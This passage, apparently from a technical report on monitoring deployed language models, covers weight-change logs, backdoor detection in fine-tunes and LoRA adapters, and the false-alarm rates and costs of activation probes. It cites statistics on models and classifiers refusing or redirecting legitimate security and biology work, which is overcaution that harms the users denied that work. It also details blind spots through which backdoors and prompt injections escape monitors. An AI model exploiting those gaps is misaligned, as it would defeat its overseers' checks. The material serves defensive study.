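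A more serious weakness of the running total is that it can miss a large change made in small steps. For small weight changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. If one update causes a divergence of 0.04, ten updates that each go a tenth of the way cause about 0.0004 each, or 0.004 in total. That is below the threshold of 0.005, although the model ends up with the same weights. The total can also grow while a model moves back and forth with no net change. Nagaraj acknowledges that the total gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the model's overall change. The paper's continuous-time version of the rule avoids the first problem by comparing the current model with the one at the last log entry. In the example, that divergence would reach about 0.0064 after four small updates and trigger an entry.

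Either rule reduces the space the logs take up, but not the computation needed to run the reference prompts after every update. A company with a large language model might run them only once an hour, but then it would not know which update in that hour caused a change.

This design has a single author, and all its tests are simulations of a classifier with 24 parameters, three possible outputs and 80 reference inputs. Nagaraj describes them as checks that the mathematics behaves as predicted. They provide no evidence about how well the log would work on a language model with billions of weights.

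### Why distance between weights is a poor measure of risk

Measuring how far the weights have moved takes less compute than running the reference prompts, but it may not show how much the model's answers have changed. The usual distance is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It treats every weight as equally important, although a model's answers can be very sensitive to some weights and hardly affected by others.

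Nagaraj compared two weight changes of equal size, one along the gradient of the loss and one at right angles to it.

| Size of the weight change | KL divergence, at right angles to the gradient | KL divergence, along the gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0085 | 0.0194 | 2.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.0764 | 0.1764 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.2114 | 0.4935 | 2.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.8371 | 2.0040 | 2.39 |

In the paper's own test, the difference was about 2.3 times, not the order of magnitude mentioned later in its discussion. The ratio depends on the model and the directions chosen.

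The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 13, 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as 3, 2 and 0. Weights that raise every logit by ten can therefore be far from the originals without changing a single answer, while a small change to the right weights could install a preference for expensive trains. Measuring the distance between the old and new weights is useful for noticing unusually active training, but it can't show whether the resulting model is worse.

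### The detection floor

Nagaraj proves that, for any test of outputs with finite resolution, some changes are too small to detect.

Let δ be the smallest divergence on the reference set that the company can distinguish from noise. Let g(ΔW) be the divergence caused by adding a change ΔW to the current weights.

1. With no change, the divergence is zero, so g(0) = 0.
2. The output probabilities vary continuously with the weights, and the softmax keeps every probability above zero. The KL divergence is therefore continuous too.
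3. By the definition of continuity, there is some distance r > 0 such that g(ΔW) < δ for every change shorter than r.

The test therefore doesn't detect any change shorter than r, whatever its direction. A better test with a smaller δ may shrink this region but can't remove it. In a simulation with a detection threshold of 0.001, Nagaraj tried changes in 20 random directions at right angles to the gradient. All 20 stayed below the threshold at a size of 0.01, and none did at 0.05.

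The theorem gives no value for r. It also treats weights as continuous, but computers store them in small steps, so r could in principle be smaller than the smallest possible step. Nagaraj also defines a quantity for the size of the largest undetectable change, and suggests using it to decide how often someone should inspect the weights directly. But for the paper's softmax model, this quantity is infinite, because raising all the logits by the same amount is undetectable, however large the amount. The paper's formula would then give an inspection frequency of zero. A company would do better to choose its own tolerance, which the formula also allows.

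The theorem also doesn't show that undetected changes are harmful. If a change is small enough, the answers to any other given prompt will stay nearly the same too, by continuity. Changes that barely affect the reference prompts but strongly affect others, such as the backdoor with the secret booking code, are more worrying. The theorem doesn't establish how common they are. Small changes can also add up, so the company should compare each day's model with the approved one as well as with the previous day's.

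The floor applies to output tests and not to hashes, but the company can't use a hash to determine which of a learning model's daily updates to worry about.

### What a test gradient can show

A reviewer might hope to learn more by giving the updated model a known batch of examples and asking for the gradient. The result is

g = ∇L(W, B),

where B is the reviewer's batch and W is the current set of weights. The training history doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose one booking assistant learned from ordinary conversations and another from conversations chosen to favour expensive trains, and both happened to end up with identical weights. They would give the same gradient on every batch, so no such test could tell which had received the selected data.

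If the weights differ, the gradients may differ too. A difference in gradients shows the reviewer that the weights have changed, but ordinary learning also changes them. Nagaraj simulated this test and reported that it detected 83% of the smallest shifts and all the larger ones, but calls the result a tautology. The simulation added the shifts directly to the gradients, which someone who only selects the training data cannot do.

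A gradient can reveal a weight change that leaves the outputs the same. Nagaraj's further conclusion, that the test is redundant because comparing outputs would reveal the same movement, is therefore too strong as a general claim. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. It multiplies the input by four whether a = b = 2 or a = 4 and b = 1, so its outputs are identical. But the gradient with respect to a is proportional to b, so it is twice as large in the first case for the same example. The gradient still can't reveal what caused the change. For that, the reviewer needs the training batches or a reliable record of them.

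### Reading the difference between two models

If the company still has the weights from before training, it can subtract them from the new ones and study the difference, ΔW. This often contains more structure than its length suggests. A singular value decomposition splits the difference for one weight matrix into simpler parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of size. Each part adds a multiple of the vector uᵢ to the layer's output when the input has a component along vᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ sets the strength of the effect.

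Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the largest parts of the weight change from fine-tuning to monitor a model without its training data. They take 20 output vectors from each of two matrices per layer and measure how closely each token's activations align with them. Their software records the highest and lowest similarity for each vector in normal traffic, and flags a request that goes outside any of these ranges.

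In tests on models with backdoors that switched off refusals, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered replies in eight of nine set-ups, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, although the paper's text gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine. Zhong and Raghunathan think the ninth set-up's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the normal traffic. A different set of trigger words gave a much better result. On three models trained to forget certain subjects, the method detected 36% to 95% of replies about those subjects.

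False alarms become rarer as the method processes more requests. If n harmless requests arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low for a given vector is at most 2/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 vectors, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2,560/n, which guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 requests. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual request often sets new highs or lows for several vectors at once. The published procedure widens the range after every alarm, so a second use of the same trigger may pass as normal. A company that relied on this method should leave flagged requests out of the range until someone has reviewed them.

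Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a million conversations through three popular open models and looked at which ones produced the most extreme similarities. They found 26 directions concerning emoji in Qwen 2.5, compared with one or two in OLMo and Llama. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method can miss topics that were in the training data. Political content made up 2–4% of the OLMo training examples they sampled, but none of the directions reflected it. It can find a backdoor only if some of the conversations contain the trigger.

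### Screening adapters without running them

A website that hosts thousands of adapters can't easily run them all, and wouldn't know which triggers to try. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) classifies LoRA adapters from their weights. LoRA is a common kind of adapter that stores each weight change as the product of two thin matrices. The detector uses five statistics from each of four attention matrices in one layer, including how much of the change is concentrated in its largest part.

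Suppose one adapter has singular values 7, 1 and 1, and another has 5, 5 and 1. Both adapters' weight changes have the same length, √51, or about 7.1. But the largest value makes up 78% of the sum of the singular values in the first adapter and 45% in the second. A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, so the researchers expected a backdoored adapter to look more like the first.

The detector correctly classified all 50 harmless and all 50 backdoored test adapters for each of three model families. Length alone separated the two groups poorly, with average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.61, while the measures of shape had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.98. These results are better evidence against relying on distance than the 2.3-fold difference in Nagaraj's small simulation, because they come from real language models.

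The perfect score needs some caution. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 harmless adapters, but with a sample that size, the true false-alarm rate for one model family could be as high as about 6%. On a site with 10,000 adapters, that would mean hundreds of false alarms. The test backdoors also used the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples, and the researchers assumed the attacker wasn't trying to evade the detector.

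*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple statistics of length perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. This seems to contradict the weak result for length. The number of matrices measured may partly explain the difference, since this study used 196 across all 28 layers and the weak result came from four in one layer. Length also depends on how long and how fast an adapter was trained, so it may detect backdoors well among adapters made with one recipe but badly among those that strangers upload.

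### From a detected change to a description

None of these statistics shows that the travel company's assistant has learned to recommend expensive trains. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for such content by comparing the two models' logits on the same text. If fine-tuning has made "premium" slightly more likely even in a passage about cooking, that is a clue to what the model learned, whether or not the word ever appears in a reply. The method groups the affected tokens, so several changes from one round of training can appear separately.

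*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a fine-tuned model to report what the fine-tuning changed. The researchers made 4,760 small fine-tunes of a model, each with a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter that, when added to a fine-tuned model, makes it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the other 100, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. The score was 1.38 when the researchers put 20 ordinary questions to each model and had another model guess the topic from the replies. The adapter had no access to the secret codes, and it still scored above 4.5 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

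The hidden topics were simple, and each fine-tune had only one. Goel and colleagues trained a separate adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned. It worked well, but an adapter trained for either task was essentially useless for the other. To find out what somebody had taught its assistant, the travel company would therefore have to guess what kind of tampering to expect and train on thousands of example fine-tunes that resembled it.

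## False alarms

False alarms are an even bigger problem for live-traffic monitors than for a detector that screens adapters, because the monitors check millions of exchanges a day and very few are harmful.

### Base rates

Suppose a chatbot provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. Anthropic's two-stage system flagged about that share of traffic in its shadow deployment. The provider's monitor flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones a day, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

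In general, the share of alarms that are right is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f),

where b is the base rate (the share of exchanges that are harmful), d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Detection rate of 100% | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
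| Detection rate of 50% | 50 | 5,000 | 1.0% |
| False positive rate of 0.005% | 90 | 500 | 15.3% |
| False positive rate of 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 1,000 harmful exchanges a day | 900 | 5,000 | 15.3% |
| 10 harmful exchanges a day | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

Even perfect detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, because the 5,000 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise that share as much as a tenfold increase in harmful traffic. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the original 5,090 alarms would take 424 hours a day, or full-time work for 53 people.

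Computer security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At the same false positive rate, a detection rate of 70% would reduce that share to 58%. These figures are based on assumptions, which Axelsson wanted replaced with measurements.

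Axelsson also expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. Intruders can take advantage of this. According to Axelsson, security specialists had long known that the best time to get past an electronic alarm was during the working day, when staff were used to it going off for no reason.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) recommends analysing false positives as closely as correct detections. For example, a chatbot provider could sort a week's false alarms by subject. If a third of them came from chemistry homework, it could add such questions to its monitor's training data, labelled "harmless".

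### From a high AUROC to a usable alarm

Developers often summarise a monitor's quality by its AUROC. Anyone who concludes from a high AUROC that the alarms will be usable is making four further assumptions:

1. The monitor detects many bad cases at a low false positive rate.
2. A threshold chosen on old data gives the same false positive rate on new data.
3. The false positive rate for one check is also the rate for one task, which is what a reviewer has to investigate.
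4. Enough of the alarms are right to be worth investigating.

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't support the last assumption, which fails in the chatbot example. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how the other assumptions can fail too.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a monitor's detection rate against its false positive rate across all thresholds. False positive rates below 5% take up only a twentieth of the curve's width, so a monitor that detects nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would have an AUROC of 0.95. It would still be useless to a company that can't accept a false positive rate above 5%.

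Something close to this happened in Gao's main experiment, which used AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing an attacker's instruction. Before the agent acted, the monitor used the agent's activations to predict whether it would obey. Gao ran each case ten times, because the agent might obey on some attempts and not others. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any attempt in which the agent did not obey, and as a detection if it flagged any attempt in which the agent did.

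One monitor averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUROC of 0.922. No attempt scored above the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, so the monitor raised no false alarms but also detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. With 38 cases, this result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

The table shows this result with others from the same study. "Activations and text" means that the monitor combined a probe with a text classifier.

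| What the monitor predicted | Signals | AUROC | False alarms / detections at the 5% setting | False alarms / detections at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high-stakes | Activations and text | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| Whether the model will refuse | Activations and text | 0.935 | 2.4% / 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| Whether the agent will obey the attacker | Activations at the last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
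| Whether the agent will obey the attacker | Activations and text | 0.799 | 0% / 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| Whether the agent will obey the attacker | Average activations | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |

The 0.922 AUROC is for single attempts, while the other AUROCs are for the same units as the alarms, which explains part of the gap between the high AUROC and the zero detections. The first two rows are more encouraging, since adding activations to the text monitor raised detection of high-stakes messages at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2%. Neither monitor reached the 80% that Gao had required in advance, but a company with other safeguards might accept less.

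The monitor with the highest AUROC can also be the wrong choice. When Gao trained the refusal probe to do well at false positive rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a similar attempt for the 5% setting made detection worse, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't justify copying the method.

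Thresholds did not carry over to new data in the prompt-injection test. Those intended to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0%, or 14 and 15 false alarms in 75 cases. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. The old and new cases came from the same benchmark and differed mainly in the users' tasks. Live traffic can change much more, for instance during a rail strike.

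This experiment covers only one small model, one layer and one kind of attack, and Gao classifies the sample as insufficient because the plan had required at least 40 cases in which the agent obeyed. The results show that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee usable alarms, but they can't show how often activation monitors fail.

A probe can have a fairly high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognise a wrong tool call from the activations at its last token. They tested 18 models on 750 examples each and excluded the models that made too many errors. For most of the remaining models, the probes had AUROCs above 0.80. With the threshold set to detect 90% of the wrong calls, the probes also flagged an average of about 34% of the correct calls by models with 70 billion weights, and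 50–60% of those by models with about eight billion.

Wrong calls are much more common than misuse, so the base rate is less of a problem here. Suppose a large model makes 1,000 calls and 100 are wrong. The probe flags 90 wrong calls and 306 correct ones, so 23% of its alarms are right. That is far better than in the chatbot example, but the probe flags 40% of all calls. The booking assistant could not reasonably ask its customers to confirm that many searches.

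The probes may still be useful as a first filter, because they can catch errors that format checks miss, such as a correctly formatted search for 16 October instead of 9 October. Yeats and colleagues also found that probes trained on some kinds of error recognised other kinds reasonably well. However, the test calls were short and clearly specified. Each model's test set also contained only 225 examples, perhaps 20 to 40 of them wrong, so the rates for individual models are imprecise.

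### What counts as one alarm

A false positive rate always refers to some unit, such as a token, a message or a whole task. Suppose the booking assistant makes ten model calls to arrange a trip, and a monitor with a 5% false positive rate checks each one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a harmless task is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 0.401, or about 40%.

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% with five checks and 64% with 20. To keep that chance at 5% for a ten-call task with one check per call, a company would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per check.

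The monitor's mistakes may not be independent. The share of tasks with a false alarm could be anywhere from 5%, if the mistakes always fell on the same tasks, to 50%, if no two fell on the same task. The company therefore has to measure false alarms over whole tasks, because the rate per check doesn't determine the rate per task, however much data it collects on single checks.

In Gao's data, the detection rate varied widely with the choice of unit. With one attempt per case, the text monitor detected 36% of the cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker, at the 5% setting. With ten attempts per case it detected 5%, partly because the threshold has to be higher when a case has ten chances to cause a false alarm. When Gao analysed each of the ten attempts separately at the 10% setting, the detection rate ranged from 5% to 94%. The samples are small, but the range suggests that a rate measured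 over retries may not hold for an agent that tries only once.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

As in the replay tests, the company sets its threshold from the scores of known harmless cases, and it needs enough of them to support the false positive rate it claims. Let α be the highest false positive rate the company will accept, and let δ be the highest acceptable probability that the true rate exceeds α.

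1. Suppose the company uses the highest score among m harmless cases as its threshold, and raises an alarm only above it.
2. Let s be the score that a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The true false positive rate is above α only if the threshold is below s.
3. That requires all m cases to have scored below s. If they are independent, the probability is (1 − α)ᵐ.
4. The company needs (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, which gives m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

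For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05:

| Highest acceptable false positive rate | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

These are minimums. With only 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score, and one unusual case could raise it so much that the monitor detects almost nothing. A larger sample lets the company choose a lower threshold with the same confidence. For a 5% limit, Gao could use the second-highest of 100 scores in the prompt-injection test and the 12th-highest of 372 in the refusal test.

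The chatbot provider can easily collect even 5,990 cases. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of that size will usually contain no harmful ones, so nobody has to label it first. It is harder to make sure the cases are independent. Six thousand messages from 50 customers are much less informative than one message from each of 6,000 customers, and ten retries of the same task count as one case. The sample must also resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. The formula does not account for changes in what customers ask, and it does not estimate how many harmful exchanges the monitor will catch.

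### Who gets the false alarms

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange, someone who sends 2,000 harmless messages a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors fell on everyone at random. In practice, people whose ordinary work resembles an attack get far more false alarms than others.

Security staff are the best-documented group. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 43.8% of those about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of the requests to analyse logs.

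The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers removed those statements from the refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate for the whole group fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attacks, because attackers often make them too.

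These were refusals by 2024 models themselves, not alarms from a separate monitor, and the researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. The figures therefore don't measure false positive rates for current monitors, but a monitor trained on similar examples could easily make the same mistakes.

Newer classifiers have drawn similar complaints. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), Helton described asking Anthropic's coding assistant about new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request as a cyber violation. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Matt Suiche, a security specialist, who found that just asking Claude Fable 5 for secure code switched the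 user to a weaker model.

Suiche suspected that the safeguard reacted to keywords. In the study of the defence competition, Campbell and colleagues found that attack vocabulary and authorisation claims predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.572. The embedding of the whole request predicted them better, with an AUROC of 0.827. Those models apparently reacted to how similar a request's meaning was to that of harmful requests, and defenders would find it harder to avoid this similarity than to avoid particular words. Fable's classifier may work differently, and individual complaints can't establish its error rate.

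*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions redirected to a less capable model. The company expected many false positives, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced these redirections by about 85%. Anthropic says the new version still generally flags harmful requests and dual-use ones, which have both beneficial and dangerous applications, but it gives no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from a more permissive setting.

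Fable 5 still redirects professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic intends this, so it wouldn't count a redirected vaccine researcher as a false positive, although the researcher loses as much as from a classifier error. Policy changes can also look like gains in accuracy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards per coding session, partly because the company now lets the model search for software vulnerabilities.

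### Remedies and their limits

The usual remedy is a second review of whatever the monitor flags. In the chatbot example, suppose a slower monitor checks the 5,090 flagged exchanges and again flags 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 86 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges, so 46% of the remaining alarms are correct. The 2% may be optimistic if the provider measured it on ordinary traffic, because the second monitor is more likely to flag a harmless exchange if the first one did.

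OpenAI sends alerts about its internal coding agents to human reviewers. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, its system monitored tens of millions of agent runs in five months and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or roughly seven a day. Many of these came from deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but comparing alerts with employee reports can't reveal cases that both missed.

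Some alarms remain doubtful even after experts review them. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, but couldn't be certain whether the people involved intended harm. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson cites the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who would want to see a researcher's publications, institution and funding before judging whether the work belonged to a weapons programme. Prompt logs contain little of this information. Wain-Hobson gives more weight than Koblentz to the users' attempts to hide their identity.

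A shadow deployment, in which the monitor raises alarms but doesn't block anything, lets the provider estimate the false positive rate before it affects customers. When harmful exchanges are very rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the overall alarm rate is a good approximation. It doesn't measure how many attacks the monitor misses. The trial also gives customers no reason to complain or attackers to change their methods, because nothing is blocked yet.

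An overall false alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. In Gao's prompt-injection test, the text monitor's false alarm rate at the 5% setting was 2.7% overall but 14.3% for tasks involving the messaging program Slack. Separate thresholds can reduce false alarms for particular groups, but each group needs its own sample. To certify a 0.05% limit for malware analysts, for example, a provider needs 5,990 independent harmless cases from those analysts.

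The provider also has to know who belongs to the group. A claim of authorisation in the prompt is easy to fake, so Anthropic verifies security professionals and adjusts its safeguards to their level of access. One level covers work such as malware analysis, and another covers authorised penetration testing. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also describes identity checks for high-risk security work. Such programmes are less useful to people who can't easily prove what they do, and an attacker using a stolen verified account gets the looser safeguards.

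Providers can also reduce the harm from each false alarm by matching the response to the level of suspicion. They could record a mildly suspicious exchange, send a more suspicious one to a weaker model, and block only the worst. An answer from a weaker model usually harms a customer less than a refusal, but customers can object or try again only if they know about the switch. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards against helping to develop advanced language models. After AI researchers protested, it made them visible and apologised, as Fortune (2026) reports. An automated agent may not notice a switch or a refusal, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave a system exposed while reporting the task as complete.

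If there are too few harmless cases to support any threshold, the monitor can abstain. Gao did this in a test of web agents, where a probe had an AUROC of 0.874 but only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration. That was too few for even a 10% limit, so Gao's software set the threshold to infinity and the probe raised no alarms. A dashboard would show a false positive rate of zero, which an operator could mistake for excellent performance, so it should display "not calibrated" instead. The traffic also goes unmonitored until there are enough cases, so the travel company would need a safeguard that doesn't depend on a score, such as asking the customer to confirm every payment.

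## Storage and computing costs

A safeguard that checks every request costs money even if it never raises an alarm. The cost depends mostly on which signal the company records, because a model's activations take over 300,000 times as much space as the text that produced them.

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token's activations take up about 16 KB per layer, or 1.3 MB across all 80 layers. An exchange of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 1.3 GB of activations but only about 4 KB of text. A million such exchanges produce about 1.3 petabytes (1.3 million gigabytes) of activations and 4 GB of text.

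Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* gives a standard single-region rate of $0.000027397 per gibibyte per hour, or about $0.02 per gibibyte (1.07 GB) per month. At that rate, a month's storage for a million exchanges costs:

| What the company keeps | Size | Cost for one month |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 PB | $24,400 |
| Activations from one layer | 16 TB | $305 |
| One layer, compressed to 32 numbers per token | 64 GB | $1.19 |
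| Text | 4 GB | $0.07 |
| One probe score per token | 2 GB | $0.04 |
| One probe score per exchange | 2 MB | Under $0.01 |

These figures are for one vector per token per layer. Also recording activations inside the attention and MLP components would multiply the values in the first two rows.

Archive storage has a much lower monthly price, about $1,500 for the full activations, but Google Cloud charges for at least 365 days. The company would therefore owe about $17,600 even if it deleted the data after a week. Reading everything back once would cost another $61,000.

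Writing text files to cloud storage can cost more than keeping them there. Google Cloud charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes to standard storage, so saving a million exchanges as separate files costs $5, almost 70 times the monthly storage charge. According to AWS's *Amazon S3*, the service's "infrequent access" classes bill every file as at least 128 KB, so a 4 KB conversation costs as much to store as a 128 KB one. Putting thousands of exchanges into each file avoids both problems.

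### Storing activations or computing them again

Since activations depend only on the tokens and the weights, the company can keep the text and recompute the activations when needed. By the earlier rule of thumb for a forward pass, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to process 1,000 tokens. If a GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour (both assumptions), recomputing the activations for a million exchanges of this length takes 97 GPU-hours and costs about $290. That is just over 1% of the price of storing those activations for a month, and an investigation would rarely need all of them.

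Recomputing alone can't show whether the server was running the right weights, because the approved copy shows only what the server should have computed. To check the weights, the company has to record something from the live computation. The compressed fingerprints described earlier are enough, and Karvonen and colleagues put their usual size at 5–20 bytes per token. A million exchanges would therefore need at most 20 GB, which costs about $0.37 a month to store. Fingerprints are much less useful for training a new probe, since they discard most of the detail in the vector.

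Researchers who study how activations change during a reply have more reason to save them. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) required about 3 TB of storage, mostly for activations. That much space would hold the full activations of only about 2,300 exchanges with the 80-layer model. The project's largest use of computing was generating text while saving the activations, which slowed generation substantially.

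### Getting the signal out of the GPU

Besides storing the signal, the company has to pay to compute it, move it off the GPU, and have people or other models review the results.

A linear probe needs very little computation, while a separate classifier needs more, as well as its own GPU memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared the two on a Llama model with three billion weights. Peak memory was 6.5–7.0 GB with a probe and 8.0–22.8 GB with a separate guard model, depending on the guard model's size.

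The overhead of moving activations depends heavily on the software. Yu and colleagues compared their capture tool, DMI-Lib, with several alternatives on an H100 GPU, using models with 4 to 14 billion weights. In the table, the batch tests used a fixed set of requests, and the live tests used requests arriving at random times.

| Software | What it captured | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib, batch | One vector per layer, plus the final outputs | 1.0–3.3% |
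| DMI-Lib, batch | Seven points per layer | 0.4–6.8% |
| PyTorch hooks, batch | Seven points per layer | 34–60% |
| NNsight, batch | Seven points per layer | 54–71% |
| TensorRT-LLM debug mode, live | One vector per layer | About twice as long per token at low load |
| vLLM-Hook, live | One vector per layer | 10–15 times as long to the first token |

PyTorch hooks, the standard way to attach extra code to a model, and NNsight, a research library for inspecting models, both interrupt the GPU's work. A fast server prepares a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it for every token, but an ordinary hook returns control to the main processor, which prevents the replay. When Yu and colleagues removed DMI-Lib's buffer on the GPU, the slowdown during text generation rose from 5% to 64%. Almost 95% of the larger slowdown came from slower computation rather than from copying data.

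The vLLM-Hook result may be out of date because Yu and colleagues cite the plug-in's first version. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a later version that can also analyse the captured signals.

DMI-Lib's low figures apply only while the connection between the GPU and the main processor can keep up. In a test where the model only read prompts, the work that produces activations fastest, a small set of capture points slowed it by 13–32%. With all 325 points on, including the attention patterns, the slowdown was 575–726%. A larger buffer only postponed the backlog. Dropping the records of some requests reduced the slowdown from 692% to 56%, which is still too much for most live services.

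The 80-layer model should be less likely to overload the connection if the company captures only one vector per layer. At the speed assumed above, each GPU reads about 2,900 tokens and produces 3.7 GB of activations a second, while a modern connection carries tens of gigabytes a second. Wider models also produce fewer activations for the same amount of computation. This conclusion is calculated rather than measured, as Yu and colleagues tested no model with more than 14 billion weights.

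The main tests also kept the database in memory. In a separate test, writing to disk added almost 5% to the total time. The buffer also uses memory that the model could otherwise use, which reduced the largest batch Qwen3-14B could process from 124 requests to 116.

If the company needs only probe scores, it can avoid most of these costs. Gao found that capturing one layer of a seven-billion-weight model caused no measurable delay for a single request and a 0.067% delay for a batch of eight. These figures exclude the time needed to run the probe. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 linear probes at once alongside Gemma-2-9B on vLLM. The probes read one layer and reduced throughput by just under 2%.

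Reading all 42 layers added more overhead, and the amount depended on the method. Holding every layer's activations until the end of the pass cut throughput by 7.2% and the space for the KV cache by 6.2%. A linear probe's score is a sum, so the server can instead add each layer's contribution as it arrives and then discard that layer's activations. For probes that average over the whole prompt, this reduced the throughput loss from 14.9% to 4.2% and the memory needed per request from 588 KB to 3.9 KB.

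GateWatch replaces the linear probes with short logical rules, broadly similar to those in *GAVEL*. Running 1,000 rules reduces throughput by 2–3%, even when they read every layer and token. The rules are easier for people to read than ordinary probes but less accurate, averaging 80.5% across 24 classification tasks, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probe on each task. Most of the 1,000 rules were synthetic copies made for the speed test, and many of the competing probes had random weights, so the test did not measure how well so many monitors would detect anything.

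### What a sample can find

A company may run the more expensive checks on only a sample of requests. The chance that a random sample of n requests includes at least one affected request is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the share of all requests affected. This is the same formula as for reference prompts.

| Share of requests affected | Sample for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 16% (Anthropic's routing fault in its worst hour) | 18 |
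| 1% | 299 |
| 0.8% (the same fault at first) | 373 |
| 0.001% (one in 100,000) | About 300,000 |

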